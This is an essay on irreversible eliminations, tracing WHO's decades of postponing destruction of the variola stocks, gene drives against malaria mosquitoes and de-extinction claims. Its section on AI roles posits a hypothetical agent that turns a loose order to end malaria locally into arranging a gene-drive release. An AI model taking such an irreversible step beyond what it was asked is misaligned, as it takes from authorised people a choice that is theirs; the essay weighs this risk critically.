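# Irreversible eliminations: what the smallpox and deliberate-extinction debates imply for AI decisions

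## What makes an elimination irreversible?

An elimination is irreversible if nobody can restore what was eliminated, except at an unacceptable cost or too late to matter. Destroying the last samples of a virus or driving a species extinct may meet this definition. Governments, scientists and ethicists have debated both at length, and their arguments now bear on artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems can recommend such acts and, when connected to software and equipment, perform them. Developers and regulators therefore need rules for what an AI system may do, and how closely people must oversee it, when nobody can undo the result.

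Smallpox is the older case. In *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, Asher (2026) reports that it killed about 300 million people in the 20th century alone. A vaccination campaign ended the disease in 1977, and no other campaign to rid the world of a human disease has reached its goal, according to the 2023 review *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*. But government laboratories in the United States and Russia hold frozen samples of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The samples could still infect people, and the World Health Organization has repeatedly put off the date for destroying them.

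The other case is *Anopheles gambiae*, a group of closely related mosquito species that carry malaria. The disease kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them children in poor countries. Researchers are developing gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population by passing to more offspring than usual. A gene drive might suppress the mosquitoes in one region or, if it spread far enough, make them extinct. *The ethics of species extinctions* (Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, 2023) found that disease-carrying mosquitoes are the most discussed example of an extinction that might be justified.

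### What the terms mean

Public health and conservation use different terms for endings of this kind. "Elimination" is the term most likely to mislead, because in public health it means something local and possibly temporary, which is much weaker than an irreversible elimination. The CDC, the US public health agency, defines the elimination of an infection as deliberately cutting new cases to zero in one area, with continued measures to stop it from coming back, and gives measles and polio as examples. According to *How absolute is zero?*, a history of malaria definitions, a 1982 conference report was apparently the first official text to separate elimination from eradication. That report described elimination as "reversible by importation of infection from other areas".

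| Term | What has ended | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination of a disease | New cases in one area | The disease in other areas |
| Eradication | The natural occurrence of a disease or organism everywhere | Samples in storage |
| Extinction of a disease agent | The agent in nature and in every laboratory | Records and data |
| Local extinction | A species in one part of its range | Populations elsewhere |
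| Full extinction | A species everywhere, with no living individual left | For some species, stored cells |

Variola virus is therefore eradicated but not extinct. The CDC's list has no example of an extinct disease agent, and destroying the remaining stocks would be an attempt to make variola extinct. The virus's present position fits the conservation category "Extinct in the Wild" fairly well. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard list of threatened species, uses this category for species that survive only in captivity, in cultivation or in populations well outside their past range, according to the Northern Territory Government's *IUCN categories*.

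It is hard to prove that a species or a virus is completely gone. The IUCN lists a species as Extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died, and it presumes this only after exhaustive surveys have found nothing. Asher reports that six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s were found in a Maryland laboratory in 2014, so destroying every known sample would not show that none remained.

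### Degrees of irreversibility

Any loss is irreversible in a sense because time runs in one direction, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Irreversibility* (2010). The word is therefore useful only if it separates some losses from others. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) examined 91 scientific articles that relied on the concept and found that about three quarters never defined it. Some articles used the word relative to a timescale, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does when it defines a change as irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the timescale in question. Others meant that no return was possible, with extinction as the standard example.

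*Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) offers a definition that also depends on who is affected. It calls a change irreversible *for a party*, which may be one person or all of humanity, when three conditions hold: the effects will probably last at least as long as the party does; the party lacks the means to undo them and cannot acquire those means; and the change destroys something that the party has reason to think has no substitute, or creates something that has no equivalent. The paper's example is a 99-year lease of Tanzanian farmland to foreign investors, which the country may outlast but the farmers who lose the land will not. The same reasoning applies to a gene drive. A government that releases one may have the money and expertise to attempt a remedy, while a neighbouring country that never agreed to the release may have neither.

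Together, these definitions break the yes-or-no question of whether an elimination is irreversible into smaller ones: whether anyone can restore what was eliminated, how much that would cost, how soon it could be done, and whether the restored thing would be the same as the original.

The judgement involved in calling a change irreversible is easiest to miss when it concerns cost. Buhr and colleagues note that "irreversible" can mean that the people involved have decided a change is too costly to reverse. A ministry that uses the word this way is reporting a budget decision, and a later ministry with more money could disagree. Whether a change counts as irreversible also depends on the time horizon. Influential work on climate tipping points, which Buhr and colleagues discuss, distinguishes a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A loss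 that people can repair in two centuries is reversible on the ethical horizon, although no one alive today would see it repaired.

Whether a copy is good enough depends on why the original mattered. Pols and Romijn observe that someone who values the Eiffel Tower for itself would not accept a rebuilt one, whereas something valued as a means to an end can be replaced by anything that serves that end. Some scientists who would destroy the variola stocks reason in this second way. They hold that existing data on the virus, including its full genetic sequence, can support the remaining research without live samples. Similarly, someone concerned about the fish that eat mosquito larvae might accept a substitute for the mosquito, while someone who values each species in its own right might not.

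Much can also be lost before a species dies out. Wienhues and colleagues describe "functional" extinction, in which individuals survive but the species no longer plays its former ecological role. Suppressing a mosquito species to very low numbers could have that effect.

### De-extinction as a test

If biotechnology could bring species back, extinction would be expensive to reverse but not necessarily permanent. Colossal Biosciences, a company in Dallas, says that it has done so. In 2025 it announced the revival of the dire wolf, a North American predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago, and on December 1, 2026 it announced two more pups. *Colossal Biosciences announces birth of two more dire wolves* (Takahashi, 2026) reports the company's claim that the work has taken four years. *AI Is Helping Bring Back the Dodo* (Kluger, 2026) reports that the company also expects to produce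 a dodo in the early 2030s, with AI helping to fill the gaps in the bird's surviving DNA. Judged by speed alone, reversing an extinction would seem comparable to a large construction project.

Most specialists reject the claim that the pups are dire wolves. They are grey wolves with 20 changes to their DNA, and the dire wolf's ancestors split from those of living wolves about 5.7 million years ago. Davinack and Daniels (2026), in *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages*, argue that a species is a continuous line of descent, so extinction ends a history as well as losing genetic information, and no reconstructed genome can restart it. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, a body of experts on the dog family, found no evidence that the first three animals resembled dire wolves rather than grey wolves, and so denied that they were even stand-ins. Gregory Kaebnick and three co-authors,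 in The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, call what de-extinction produces "at best a functional proxy of a lost species". They point out that a revived mammoth would be a genetically modified Asian elephant. They add that producing even a few animals remains very hard, and that a few animals with little genetic variety would be unlikely to form a population that does well in the wild.

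This verdict depends in part on how one defines a species, as Davinack and Daniels concede. Someone who defines species by ecological role could accept an engineered animal that filled the role. Their stronger point is that "restoration" covers at least five aims: continuing the lineage, recovering its genetic diversity, recreating its traits, resuming its function in an ecosystem, and rebuilding the community of species around it. Achieving one does not achieve the others, so anyone who calls an extinction reversible needs to say which of these aims would be met.

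The best evidence that an extinct species can truly return is a clone of the Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat. The last ibex died in 2000, but scientists had saved some of her cells, and in 2003 a clone made from them was born and lived for a few minutes. The geneticist Adam Rutherford (2025), in *Dire wolves remain very extinct*, accepts that the kid belonged to the lost species. Davinack and Daniels agree that preserved cells or embryos keep a direct link to the original population that a gene-edited relative lacks. Ben Novak, who leads a project to bring back the passenger pigeon, concedes in bioGraphic's *Extinction is Still Forever* that no advance in science will re-create the original species without a perfectly preserved genome.

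How reversible an extinction is thus depends heavily, but not only, on what people stored beforehand. The IUCN's *Guiding Principles on Creating Proxies of Extinct Species for Conservation Benefit* (2016) warns that even with good frozen samples, a species' full complexity and ecological role are unlikely to return. Storing a pathogen also carries a risk that storing ibex cells as insurance against a loss does not. Frozen variola virus is a scientific resource, but it could also bring smallpox back.

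Overstating reversibility creates a moral hazard described by the IUCN, in which people who expect later generations to revive lost species do less to prevent the loss. As an example, Kaebnick and his colleagues cite US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who told his department's employees after the 2025 announcement, "Pick your favorite species and call up Colossal." On the evidence so far, a decision-maker should treat the full extinction of a species as permanent and stored material as a modest hedge.

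### When doing nothing is also irreversible

In both cases, inaction can also cause irreversible losses, because people can die as a result. Keeping variola virus carries a small chance of accidental release, and Asher warns that a new outbreak could be devastating because countries no longer vaccinate the public against smallpox. Malaria is already killing people, and the deaths continue while governments deliberate.

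Pols and Romijn describe a simplified case in which the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and killing the tigers is the only way to save the antelopes. Either choice leads to an irreversible loss, so irreversibility alone cannot be a reason to prefer one over the other.

Real cases are less symmetrical. Destroying the virus would certainly eliminate the known stocks, whereas an accident with them is improbable but could kill many people. Malaria deaths are certain, but they count against delaying the mosquito's extinction only to the extent that extinction would prevent them and other measures would not. A decision can also be reversible when its consequences are not. A government can reverse a decision to keep its virus samples, but not a decision to destroy them, yet an accident while it keeps them would do permanent harm.

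Sunstein distinguishes two ideas of irreversibility, which helps explain why people in these debates talk past each other. One is the loss of flexibility, meaning the freedom to choose again after learning more, and the other is the loss of something unique. Delay protects flexibility, but people can die in the meantime, and their deaths are irreversible in the second sense. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes a precautionary rule under which society accepts some loss to freeze the status quo while it gathers information. With malaria mosquitoes, much of that loss would fall on children in poor countries, who seldom have a say in the decision to wait. The default, meaning what happens if nobody makes a further decision, needs the same scrutiny as any proposal to act.

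### Three roles for an AI system

An AI system might advise on an elimination, carry one out when instructed, or decide on one itself, and each role has different risks.

An AI system acting as an adviser might compare a gene drive with bed nets and vaccines for a health ministry, or estimate the chance of a laboratory accident. The dodo project uses AI in roughly this way, to identify stretches of DNA that may have shaped the bird, while people decide what to do with the findings. The main danger is that officials treat a mistaken answer as settled. A system that relied on company announcements without checking them could report that extinction is now reversible, and officials might then approve an extinction they would otherwise have refused. Much therefore depends on how well the evidence supports each argument for keeping or destroying something, when it is worth waiting to learn more,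 and what tests an AI-proposed elimination should have to pass before anyone acts on it.

AI agents carry out instructions by taking actions through software or other tools, often in long sequences. Suppose an agent manages a repository's inventory and receives an order to clear out a collection. A person has made the choice, but the order may come from someone without authority, or the agent may clear the wrong collection. A series of routine steps may also end in a loss that no instruction mentioned. The practical questions are how today's agents handle actions that nobody can undo, where they must stop for an authorised person's permission, and whether designers can build caution about side effects into a system's objective.

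When an AI system decides for itself that something should cease to exist and acts without any person having chosen that outcome, nobody with the standing to make the choice has made it. Good evidence and accurate execution would not fix that. This role makes it most pressing to settle who should decide when the effects cross borders, and whether some eliminations should be off limits whatever the benefit.

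In practice, an AI can end up making a decision that formally belongs to someone else. Officials who approve every recommendation unread have handed the decision to their adviser. A loosely worded order can also hand it over. If a district health officer tells an agent to end malaria locally, with bed nets in mind, and the agent arranges the release of a gene drive, the agent has decided on an elimination. The test is whether an identifiable person with the authority to do so chose that particular loss, knowing it was irreversible.

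## How did a decision to destroy the smallpox virus turn into decades of keeping it?

Variola virus still exists because the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) have repeatedly postponed its destruction. They have never decided to keep it for good. As recently as 2011 they reaffirmed that the last stocks should be destroyed, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), and WHO still files the subject under the heading "destruction of variola virus stocks". A postponement in 2002 also changed what happens if the member states make no decision.

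The World Health Assembly, where member states take WHO's main decisions, makes these decisions. The table shows the default that each of the Assembly's main steps left in place.

| Year | Step taken by the Assembly | Default if it did nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Resolution WHA49.10 | Destruction due on 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | Resolution WHA52.10 | Permission to keep the stocks runs out in 2002 |
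| 2002 | Resolution WHA55.15 | Stocks stay, with no end date |
| 2007 | Resolution WHA60.1 | Stocks stay, with a major review for the 2011 Assembly |
| 2011 | Decision WHA64(11) | Stocks stay, with a new debate after three years |
| 2016 | Agreement to return to the subject | Stocks stay, with a debate in 2019 |
| 2024 | Discussion of a report | Stocks stay, with a review in 2029 or sooner |

### Two repositories, held on trust

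WHO began to reduce the number of laboratories holding the virus before the disease had disappeared. In a 1975 survey, 74 laboratories reported having samples, according to *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* (2009), Jonathan Tucker's history of the dispute for an arms control journal. In 1978 a laboratory accident in Birmingham, England, infected two people and killed one of them. In 1980 the Assembly urged every country with samples to destroy them or send them to one of four WHO centres.

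By 1983 only two authorised repositories remained, the CDC in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. Both had been WHO reference laboratories during the eradication campaign and so already had the largest collections. WHO had no power to check what other countries did with their samples, so the consolidation relied on good faith. Its authority over the two repositories was also limited, and in 1994 the Russian government moved its collection to Vector, a research centre near Novosibirsk in Siberia, without asking WHO first. Any deadline for destruction would depend on the cooperation of the two governments that held the virus.

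### Two deadlines pass

In 1990 a WHO scientific committee recommended destroying all known stocks of the virus by the end of 1993, once scientists had recorded the DNA sequences of representative strains. The sequencing ran late, other scientists objected to the plan, and WHO postponed the destruction.

In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to the United States and told the CIA that the Soviet Union had stockpiled tons of smallpox virus as a weapon. He also claimed that Vector had taken part. His account raised a new objection to destroying the virus, because if he was right, there might be hidden stocks that would remain whatever the Assembly decided. The Assembly nevertheless recommended in 1996 that the two repositories destroy their collections on 30 June 1999.

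Before that day came, the US government had grown doubtful. In 1998 it asked the Institute of Medicine, a policy analysis arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, to assess the scientific need for more work with the virus. In March 1999 the institute's expert committee endorsed further work with three goals: better diagnostic tests, a safer vaccine and at least two antiviral drugs that worked in different ways. The government had asked about research needs, a narrower question than whether to keep the virus. But supporters of delay now had specific goals to wait for.

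### Destroy unless renewed

In May 1999 the Assembly approved a three-year programme of research with live virus at the two repositories, under what Tucker describes as US pressure. The United States wanted no end date for the programme, but India insisted on an amendment to stop all work with live virus at the end of 2002 unless the Assembly decided to extend it. Delegates adopted the amended resolution by acclamation.

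The terms were strict on paper. The Assembly authorised "temporary" retention until 2002 at the latest (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2001), subject to annual review (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2002). It also told the Director-General, who heads WHO, to appoint experts to establish "what research, if any" countries needed before they could agree on a date for destruction. The research was meant to clear the way for destroying the virus. Anyone who wanted to keep it beyond 2002 would need a new decision, so inaction would favour those who wanted it destroyed.

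The experts became the WHO Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research. At its third meeting, in December 2001, the committee reported considerable progress but doubted that scientists could finish the essential work, including the development of antiviral drugs, by the end of 2002. Researchers were also making progress on a way to test treatments in animals, and in discussing it the committee identified further studies that would need live virus after the deadline. Its main recommendation was that countries seriously consider another extension.

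At the same meeting, the committee briefly discussed a partial alternative, keeping fewer samples. It agreed that the repositories' need for such a wide range should be considered further before the end of 2002. The CDC had 451 samples at the time. When Tucker wrote in 2009, it still had 451, representing 229 strains, and Vector had 691, representing 120.

The Assembly took up the committee's advice in May 2002, a few months after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters in the United States. Its resolution, WHA55.15, reproduced in the National Library of Medicine's online history *Smallpox*, authorises "further, temporary, retention" of the stocks for research but gives no end date. Under the resolution, countries should set a new date for destruction when the research results "allow consensus to be reached on the timing". The Director-General had proposed almost the same formula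 five months earlier, but with a call to complete the research "as quickly as possible", a phrase that does not appear in the resolution.

### Keep until all agree

India's amendment would have ended the programme if countries failed to agree. The 2002 resolution reversed this, so the programme has continued for as long as they have not agreed on a date for destroying the virus. A country that wants to keep the virus need only decline to accept a date, and the two countries that store it have been best placed to do so.

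The resolution's limits apply only to approved research, which must be "outcome-oriented and time-limited", so each project should have an end. The resolution does not limit how many projects may follow one another or specify which results would make the stocks unnecessary. A programme of temporary projects can therefore continue indefinitely.

It is harder to say whether the old default would have led to destruction. The Assembly extended the programme in 2002 even though those who wanted an extension then had to justify it, and fear of bioterrorism might have led it to grant later extensions too. But India's amendment guaranteed that supporters of retention would have to make their case again before a fixed date. Once that requirement was gone, a committee's opinion that research was nearly complete mattered much less, because no permission was about to expire.

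### How the oversight works

In 2001 the advisory committee had 16 members, drawn from every WHO region, and about ten scientific advisers. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee oversees all research with live variola virus, inspections of the two repositories, sequencing of stored strains and distribution of viral DNA to other researchers. It reports to the Assembly every year and can recommend keeping or destroying the stocks, but it cannot order either.

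Research proposals usually come from one of the two repositories. The committee assesses each proposal, and WHO's secretariat decides whether to approve it. In 2018 the secretariat approved ten ongoing projects. A project must promise a direct benefit to public health, and Tucker notes that scientific interest alone is not enough. Researchers must publish their results or post summaries. They may work with live virus only in the maximum-containment laboratory at one of the two repositories, and WHO prohibits them from genetically engineering it. The 2007 resolution also requires that member states have access to the resulting medicines, vaccines and tests, according to the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024) of the committee.

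Under these rules, the committee screens projects one at a time. It could apply all of them faithfully for decades without having to consider whether the whole programme should end. It has considered that question when the Assembly or the secretariat raised it.

WHO also inspects the two repositories. Its teams visited them in October 1999 and February 2000, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000), and the 2007 resolution set the visits at every two years. In the 2019 round, one international team was to inspect both sites using a European standard that covers 16 elements of laboratory risk management. WHO publishes the inspection reports. Successive teams have concluded that the stocks are stored securely, while recommending improvements.

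The inspectors have limited authority. In its report on a 2017 visit to Atlanta, WHO asked the CDC for an action plan within 30 days, but stated that the CDC remained responsible for safety and that WHO accepted no responsibility for it. The inspections give other countries some assurance about how the two laboratories handle their declared samples, but the inspectors do not search for undeclared ones.

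### The stated need narrows

The 2007 resolution also asked the Director-General for a major review of the research, which the Assembly would discuss in 2011. By then, people who favoured keeping the official stocks were known as "retentionists", and those who favoured destroying them as "destructionists". A summary of press reports by KFF, a US health policy organisation, describes two days of heated debate at the 2011 Assembly. The United States and Russia led the campaign to keep the virus, and Iran led a group of countries that wanted it destroyed. Delegates rejected a US plan to postpone the matter for five years and settled on three. Their formal decision reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed, and that countries still needed to agree on a date once research crucial to handling an outbreak allowed it.

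Critics saw a gap between that policy and what the laboratories were doing. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, complained to WHO's Executive Board, a smaller group of member states that considers matters before they reach the Assembly. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, the network argued that the review had in effect found the programme to be nearing its end, so the number and scope of approved projects should have been falling towards zero. It said the committee's own 2011 report showed the opposite. The network has its own aims, but its complaint fits what had happened in 2001, when progress led to new projects.

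In 2014, at the end of the three years, the Assembly returned to the question of a timetable but set no date. The Independent had reported before the meeting that tension over Ukraine was likely to make Russia and the United States even less willing to trust each other to destroy everything. The People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing for the meeting, recorded the Director-General's proposal for an expert group on advances in biotechnology. The group concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox returning had increased. Because of these advances, destroying the stocks might no longer rule out the virus's return, which complicated a debate that had long treated destruction as final. In 2016 the Assembly asked the advisory committee to review which research still required live virus and agreed to hold a full discussion in 2019.

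Over the same period WHO showed that it could oversee destruction when countries agreed to it, but they did not agree to destroy the main collections. In January 2014 South Africa destroyed its stored fragments of variola DNA in front of WHO biosafety staff, a member of the advisory committee and other witnesses. The CDC sequenced the live virus in the forgotten vials from Maryland and found one strain that scientists had not known before. It then destroyed all the specimens, including the new strain, before witnesses.

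The committee gave its most specific account of the research need in September 2018, when its members considered vaccines, diagnostic tests and antiviral drugs separately:

- Most members saw no need to keep live virus for developing safer vaccines, beyond studies already approved.
- They were divided on whether essential diagnostic tests still required it.
- Most thought that further antiviral drugs did require it.

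The committee particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which the US Food and Drug Administration had approved in July 2018 as the first treatment for smallpox. In 2001 the committee had held that vaccine work also required live virus, but in 2018 a majority supported only one of the three original reasons for keeping it.

A narrower need might have justified setting a date for destruction, at least a conditional one. But the secretariat asked the 2019 Assembly only to note the committee's report. If India's amendment had still been in force, countries would have had to decide whether to renew the programme or let it end, with the committee's split views before them. Under the 2002 formula, the stocks remained regardless of what countries thought of the findings.

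### Mpox widens it again

In January 2024 the head of WHO's emergencies programme told the Executive Board that in 2019 people had generally regarded the orthopoxviruses, the group that includes variola, as no threat. He said WHO had been under pressure to cut back or stop its work on them (WHO, *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting*, 2024).

The global spread of mpox in 2022 changed that view. Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is caused by a relative of variola virus. From 2022 to 2024, 128 countries reported 124,753 laboratory-confirmed cases and 272 deaths, according to WHO's *Progress reports* (2025). Many countries used vaccines and drugs originally intended for smallpox. The advisory committee had mentioned monkeypox in 2018 as a possible further use of variola research. By the 2024 Board meeting, mpox had become a main part of the case. WHO's paper for that meeting reported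 the committee's view that access to live variola remained essential, and that developing and approving more antiviral drugs would not be a short-term task.

Mpox is good evidence that past work on smallpox was useful, but weaker evidence about which future studies need live *variola*, since a drug or vaccine can help against mpox even if some steps in its development don't require the smallpox virus. The committee partly recognized this distinction in November 2024, when it supported more work on rapid tests for both diseases but advised keeping the use of live variola in that work to a minimum. It also recommended developing more antiviral drugs, after noting rare cases in which mpox became resistant to tecovirimat during prolonged treatment. Switzerland asked the Board to discuss the destruction of variola separately from mpox in future, because the two subjects differ in their countermeasures,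 surveillance and research.

The Board's discussion also suggests how far opinion had moved since 2011. Of the seven countries that spoke, only Thailand called for unconditional destruction. It added that while the stocks remained, countries that wanted to keep them should pay to supply developing countries with the resulting vaccines and medicines at low cost. Comoros, speaking for WHO's African members, welcomed the committee's findings and asked for tests that clinics could use whatever their resources. Russia supported more antiviral research with live virus. The United States said that the remaining stocks should be destroyed only when the world was prepared for an outbreak and they were no longer needed for research.

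The United States formally accepts destruction, which has been the Assembly's policy since 1996. But there is no agreed threshold for preparedness, and preparedness can decline as vaccines age or fewer people are immune. A destruction date that depends on preparedness can therefore move later even while research succeeds.

### What the Assembly did in 2024

According to WHO's page on the advisory committee, the 2024 Assembly "endorsed the continuing retention of variola virus" for smallpox preparedness and for mpox prevention and response, with a review in 2029 or sooner. On its own, this wording sounds like a formal decision to keep the stocks, which would be a considerable change from the 2011 decision reaffirming that they should be destroyed.

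The documents from before and after the meeting describe something weaker. WHO's *Consolidated report by the Director-General* (2024), prepared for the Assembly, invited countries to consider whether and how the research should continue. Its closing paragraph asks the Assembly to adopt specific decisions or resolutions on seven other agenda items but proposes nothing on smallpox, so the only action before delegates was to note the report. According to the 2025 progress report, member states then "noted" that WHO-supervised variola research had brought benefits in mpox emergencies, that everyone should have access to those benefits, and that research on countermeasures should continue. The progress report does not use the word "endorsed" or mention 2029.

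PAHO's *Seventy-Seventh World Health Assembly* (2024), a summary from WHO's regional office for the Americas, records 20 decisions and 17 resolutions. None of the resolutions it lists concerns smallpox either, although it lists only those of interest to the region.

"Endorsed" is most likely WHO's own interpretation of a discussion in which support for continued research prevailed. Supporting research that uses live virus implies keeping the virus for now, but it does not settle how long to keep it or whether countries gave up the goal of destroying it. A government that still holds to the 2011 decision could reasonably say that it never agreed to replace that decision.

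The difference in wording had little practical effect. Under the 1999 terms, merely noting a report would have let permission to keep the virus expire. By 2024, noting a report was enough to keep the stocks for another five years, the interval that delegates had refused the United States in 2011.

### The position in 2026

The Assembly met again on 18–23 May 2026, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026), but there is no sign that it took a new decision on the stocks. WHO still gives the 2024 discussion as the current position, with a review due by 2029.

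The larger change in 2026 came on January 22, when the US government, one of the two custodians, announced that it had completed its withdrawal from WHO. It had stopped funding the organisation and recalled all its staff, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). WHO (2026) responded that it regretted what it called a "notification of withdrawal" and that its Executive Board would consider the issues this raised.

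Inspections have still continued. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists a visit to Vector in November 2025. Another team inspected the CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026, three months after the US announcement. WHO (2026) found nothing at the CDC that needed immediate correction, but identified areas to strengthen and asked for a follow-up action plan. The arrangement has always depended on the consent of the host governments, which the US government still gives for now.

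Consenting to a date for destruction would be a larger concession than consenting to a week's visit. The 2002 resolution makes the date depend on consensus but doesn't define whose consensus counts. If the Assembly agreed on a date in 2029, it would need the cooperation of a government that no longer considers itself a member.

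## Which arguments for keeping or destroying the virus hold up?

Most of the arguments that delegates will hear at the next review were already in print by April 2007, when the *British Medical Journal* published a debate on whether the United States and Russia should destroy their stocks. The Assembly ordered its major review of the research a month later. Edward Hammond, who directed the Sunshine Project, a group opposed to biological weapons, argued for destruction because it would be irreversible. Hammond (2007), in *Should the US and Russia destroy their stocks of smallpox virus?*, called it "an overdue step forward" that would make smallpox much less likely to kill again. John Agwunobi of the US Department of Health and Human Services believed that secret stocks almost certainly existed and that destroying the official ones would be irreversible and short-sighted, according to Infection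 Control Today's summary of the exchange, *Should the U.S. and Russia Destroy Their Stocks of Smallpox Virus?* (2007).

### Research that needs live virus

Agwunobi's main reason for keeping the virus was that doctors had no effective drug for smallpox, and that developing drugs, safer vaccines and better tests would take time. Supporters of keeping it add that good defences might discourage an attack by limiting what it could achieve. They do not claim that the US stocks deter attacks through the threat of retaliation, as nuclear weapons do. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and, as Tucker notes, would answer a smallpox attack with other kinds of force.

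This argument has weakened as the research has succeeded. After tecovirimat, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a second drug, brincidofovir, in 2021. Manufacturers make smallpox vaccine from a related virus, so they do not need variola to produce more doses.

Part of the remaining need for the virus came from regulation. Nobody can test a smallpox drug on patients, so the FDA accepts evidence from animals, but its rule calls for them to be infected with the virus that causes the disease. Critics wanted researchers to use monkeypox virus instead, which is far less dangerous to handle. The FDA was still refusing when Tucker wrote in 2009. A year later, an independent group reviewed the programme for WHO. Chatham House's *Smallpox: Threat Resurrected* (2011) reports that the group found no scientific or public health reason to hold the virus except to satisfy drug regulators,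 and that it urged researchers and regulators to find a way round the requirement.

Other scientists thought there was more to do. Grant reported in *Researchers* that Inger Damon of the CDC and two colleagues asked for the destruction to wait. People who work at the repositories know the virus better than almost anyone, but they also have an interest in the work continuing.

The research argument for keeping the virus holds up when a particular drug or test needs live variola because no substitute works. It cannot justify keeping the stocks indefinitely, because researchers could complete each of their goals.

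### Stocks that nobody has declared

Kathleen Sebelius, then the US health secretary, gave the official American case in a 2011 article, *Why we still need smallpox*, in the Deccan Herald. She agreed that the two countries should eventually destroy their samples, and said they would, but she objected to doing it then because secret or forgotten stocks might remain elsewhere. Nobody had ever checked whether all other countries had given up their samples.

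Some evidence supports this suspicion. Tucker reports that the CIA had circumstantial evidence of undeclared stocks in several countries, possibly including Iran, Iraq and North Korea, and that US officials also suspected a Russian defence ministry laboratory. US intelligence later assessed that Russia probably hides some of the virus for military use, according to Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), a republished news report. But Tucker expected that any evidence the United States could present would be classified and inconclusive.

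Hammond replied that there was no credible evidence that any terrorist group had the virus. He argued that terrorists would have to break into one of the two repositories to get it, and that they could not produce it in quantity anyway. His argument is reasonable for terrorists but weak for governments, which have their own laboratories. It also implies that the official stocks are part of the risk, because terrorists would have to steal the virus from them.

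Even if hidden stocks exist, the samples in Atlanta can protect people from them only by helping researchers develop drugs, vaccines and tests. The suspicion of hidden stocks therefore supports keeping the virus only if better defences still require it, so it depends on the argument from research. It also creates a problem for Sebelius's position: if the possibility of hidden stocks is enough to justify delay, the date for destruction will never come, because nobody can prove that there are none.

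Lev Sandakhchiev, who then headed Vector, used the same suspicion to make a different argument. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, he argued that destroying research stocks in civilian hands would not resolve doubts about secret military work. He was right about that, but Alibekov later named Vector itself as part of the Soviet weapons programme, so the label "civilian" was little guarantee against military work.

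### Uses that nobody can foresee

Some retentionists want to keep the virus for research nobody has thought of yet. In the 1990s the Harvard microbiologist Bernard Fields called it "an extremely precious resource", as reported in The Scientist's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*. Supporters hoped at the time its genome would help scientists fight HIV. In *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, Weinstein (2011) wrote that scientists were only beginning to understand how the virus can alter the human immune response, and argued that further study might require intact virus.

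The US government once took the opposite view. Hammond quotes Louis Sullivan, the health secretary in 1990, as saying there was "no scientific reason not to destroy the remaining stocks". Supporters of destruction also point out that scientists already have extensive data on the virus.

The trouble with an argument from unforeseen uses is that it could always justify keeping the virus, since some further use might turn up after every successful project. The argument would also apply to any other pathogen that countries might one day eradicate. Still, the mpox outbreak gives it some support, because research on smallpox proved useful against a disease that few governments had worried about in 2019. Putting off an irreversible choice has extra value when something may be learned first, even if nobody can name the future use. Economists call this quasi-option value.

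But this value does not require hundreds of samples or an active laboratory. Tucker reports that the research programme found little genetic variation among strains, so a small selection would probably preserve most of what researchers could learn from the collections. The samples could stay in a freezer because, unlike drug development, keeping the virus for some unknown purpose doesn't require handling it.

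### Accidents and insiders

People who want to destroy the virus argue first that keeping it is dangerous. In The Day's *Should the world's last smallpox virus be destroyed?* (2011), Lim Li Ching of the Third World Network, an advocacy group in Malaysia, asked, "Why risk it escaping and resurging again?" Chatham House counts three accidents in smallpox research laboratories since the mid-1970s, one of them fatal.

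Tucker calls the current risk "small but finite" and Sebelius calls it minuscule, but these descriptions do not settle much. Even a small annual risk adds up if the stocks are kept indefinitely. For illustration, if the chance of an escape were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one escape over 50 years would be about 5 per cent.

Theft by a member of staff is harder to guard against than a break-in. Anyone authorised to work with the virus could smuggle out a small sample and pass it on. Destructionists cite the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to Bruce Ivins, a respected microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. WHO's inspectors can examine locks, records and procedures, but they cannot rule out that a trusted scientist means harm. Destroying the stocks would prevent future thefts, though it would not recover any virus already stolen.

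The best reply to these fears is that an outbreak might be small. Tom Mack, a professor of preventive medicine, argued in an editorial published with the 2007 exchange that the number of cases was unlikely to be large and that other viruses were a greater threat. But retentionists who use his estimate to play down accidents must also accept that an attack with a hidden stock would probably be limited, which makes the need for more countermeasures less urgent.

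A rough comparison can combine the two dangers. Let *h* be the yearly chance of an outbreak from a source outside the repositories, *a* the yearly chance of one from an accident or theft at the repositories, and *r* the share of the resulting harm that further research with live virus would prevent. If the outbreaks would be equally bad and *r* is small, keeping the virus saves lives on balance only when

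*h* × *r* > *a*.

If *h* were 1 in 1,000 and further research would reduce the harm by a tenth, the repositories would need to keep *a* below about 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows the true figures, but the comparison shows why intelligence about hidden stocks cannot decide the matter by itself. Such intelligence raises *h*, while each new drug or vaccine lowers *r* because it leaves less for further research to add.

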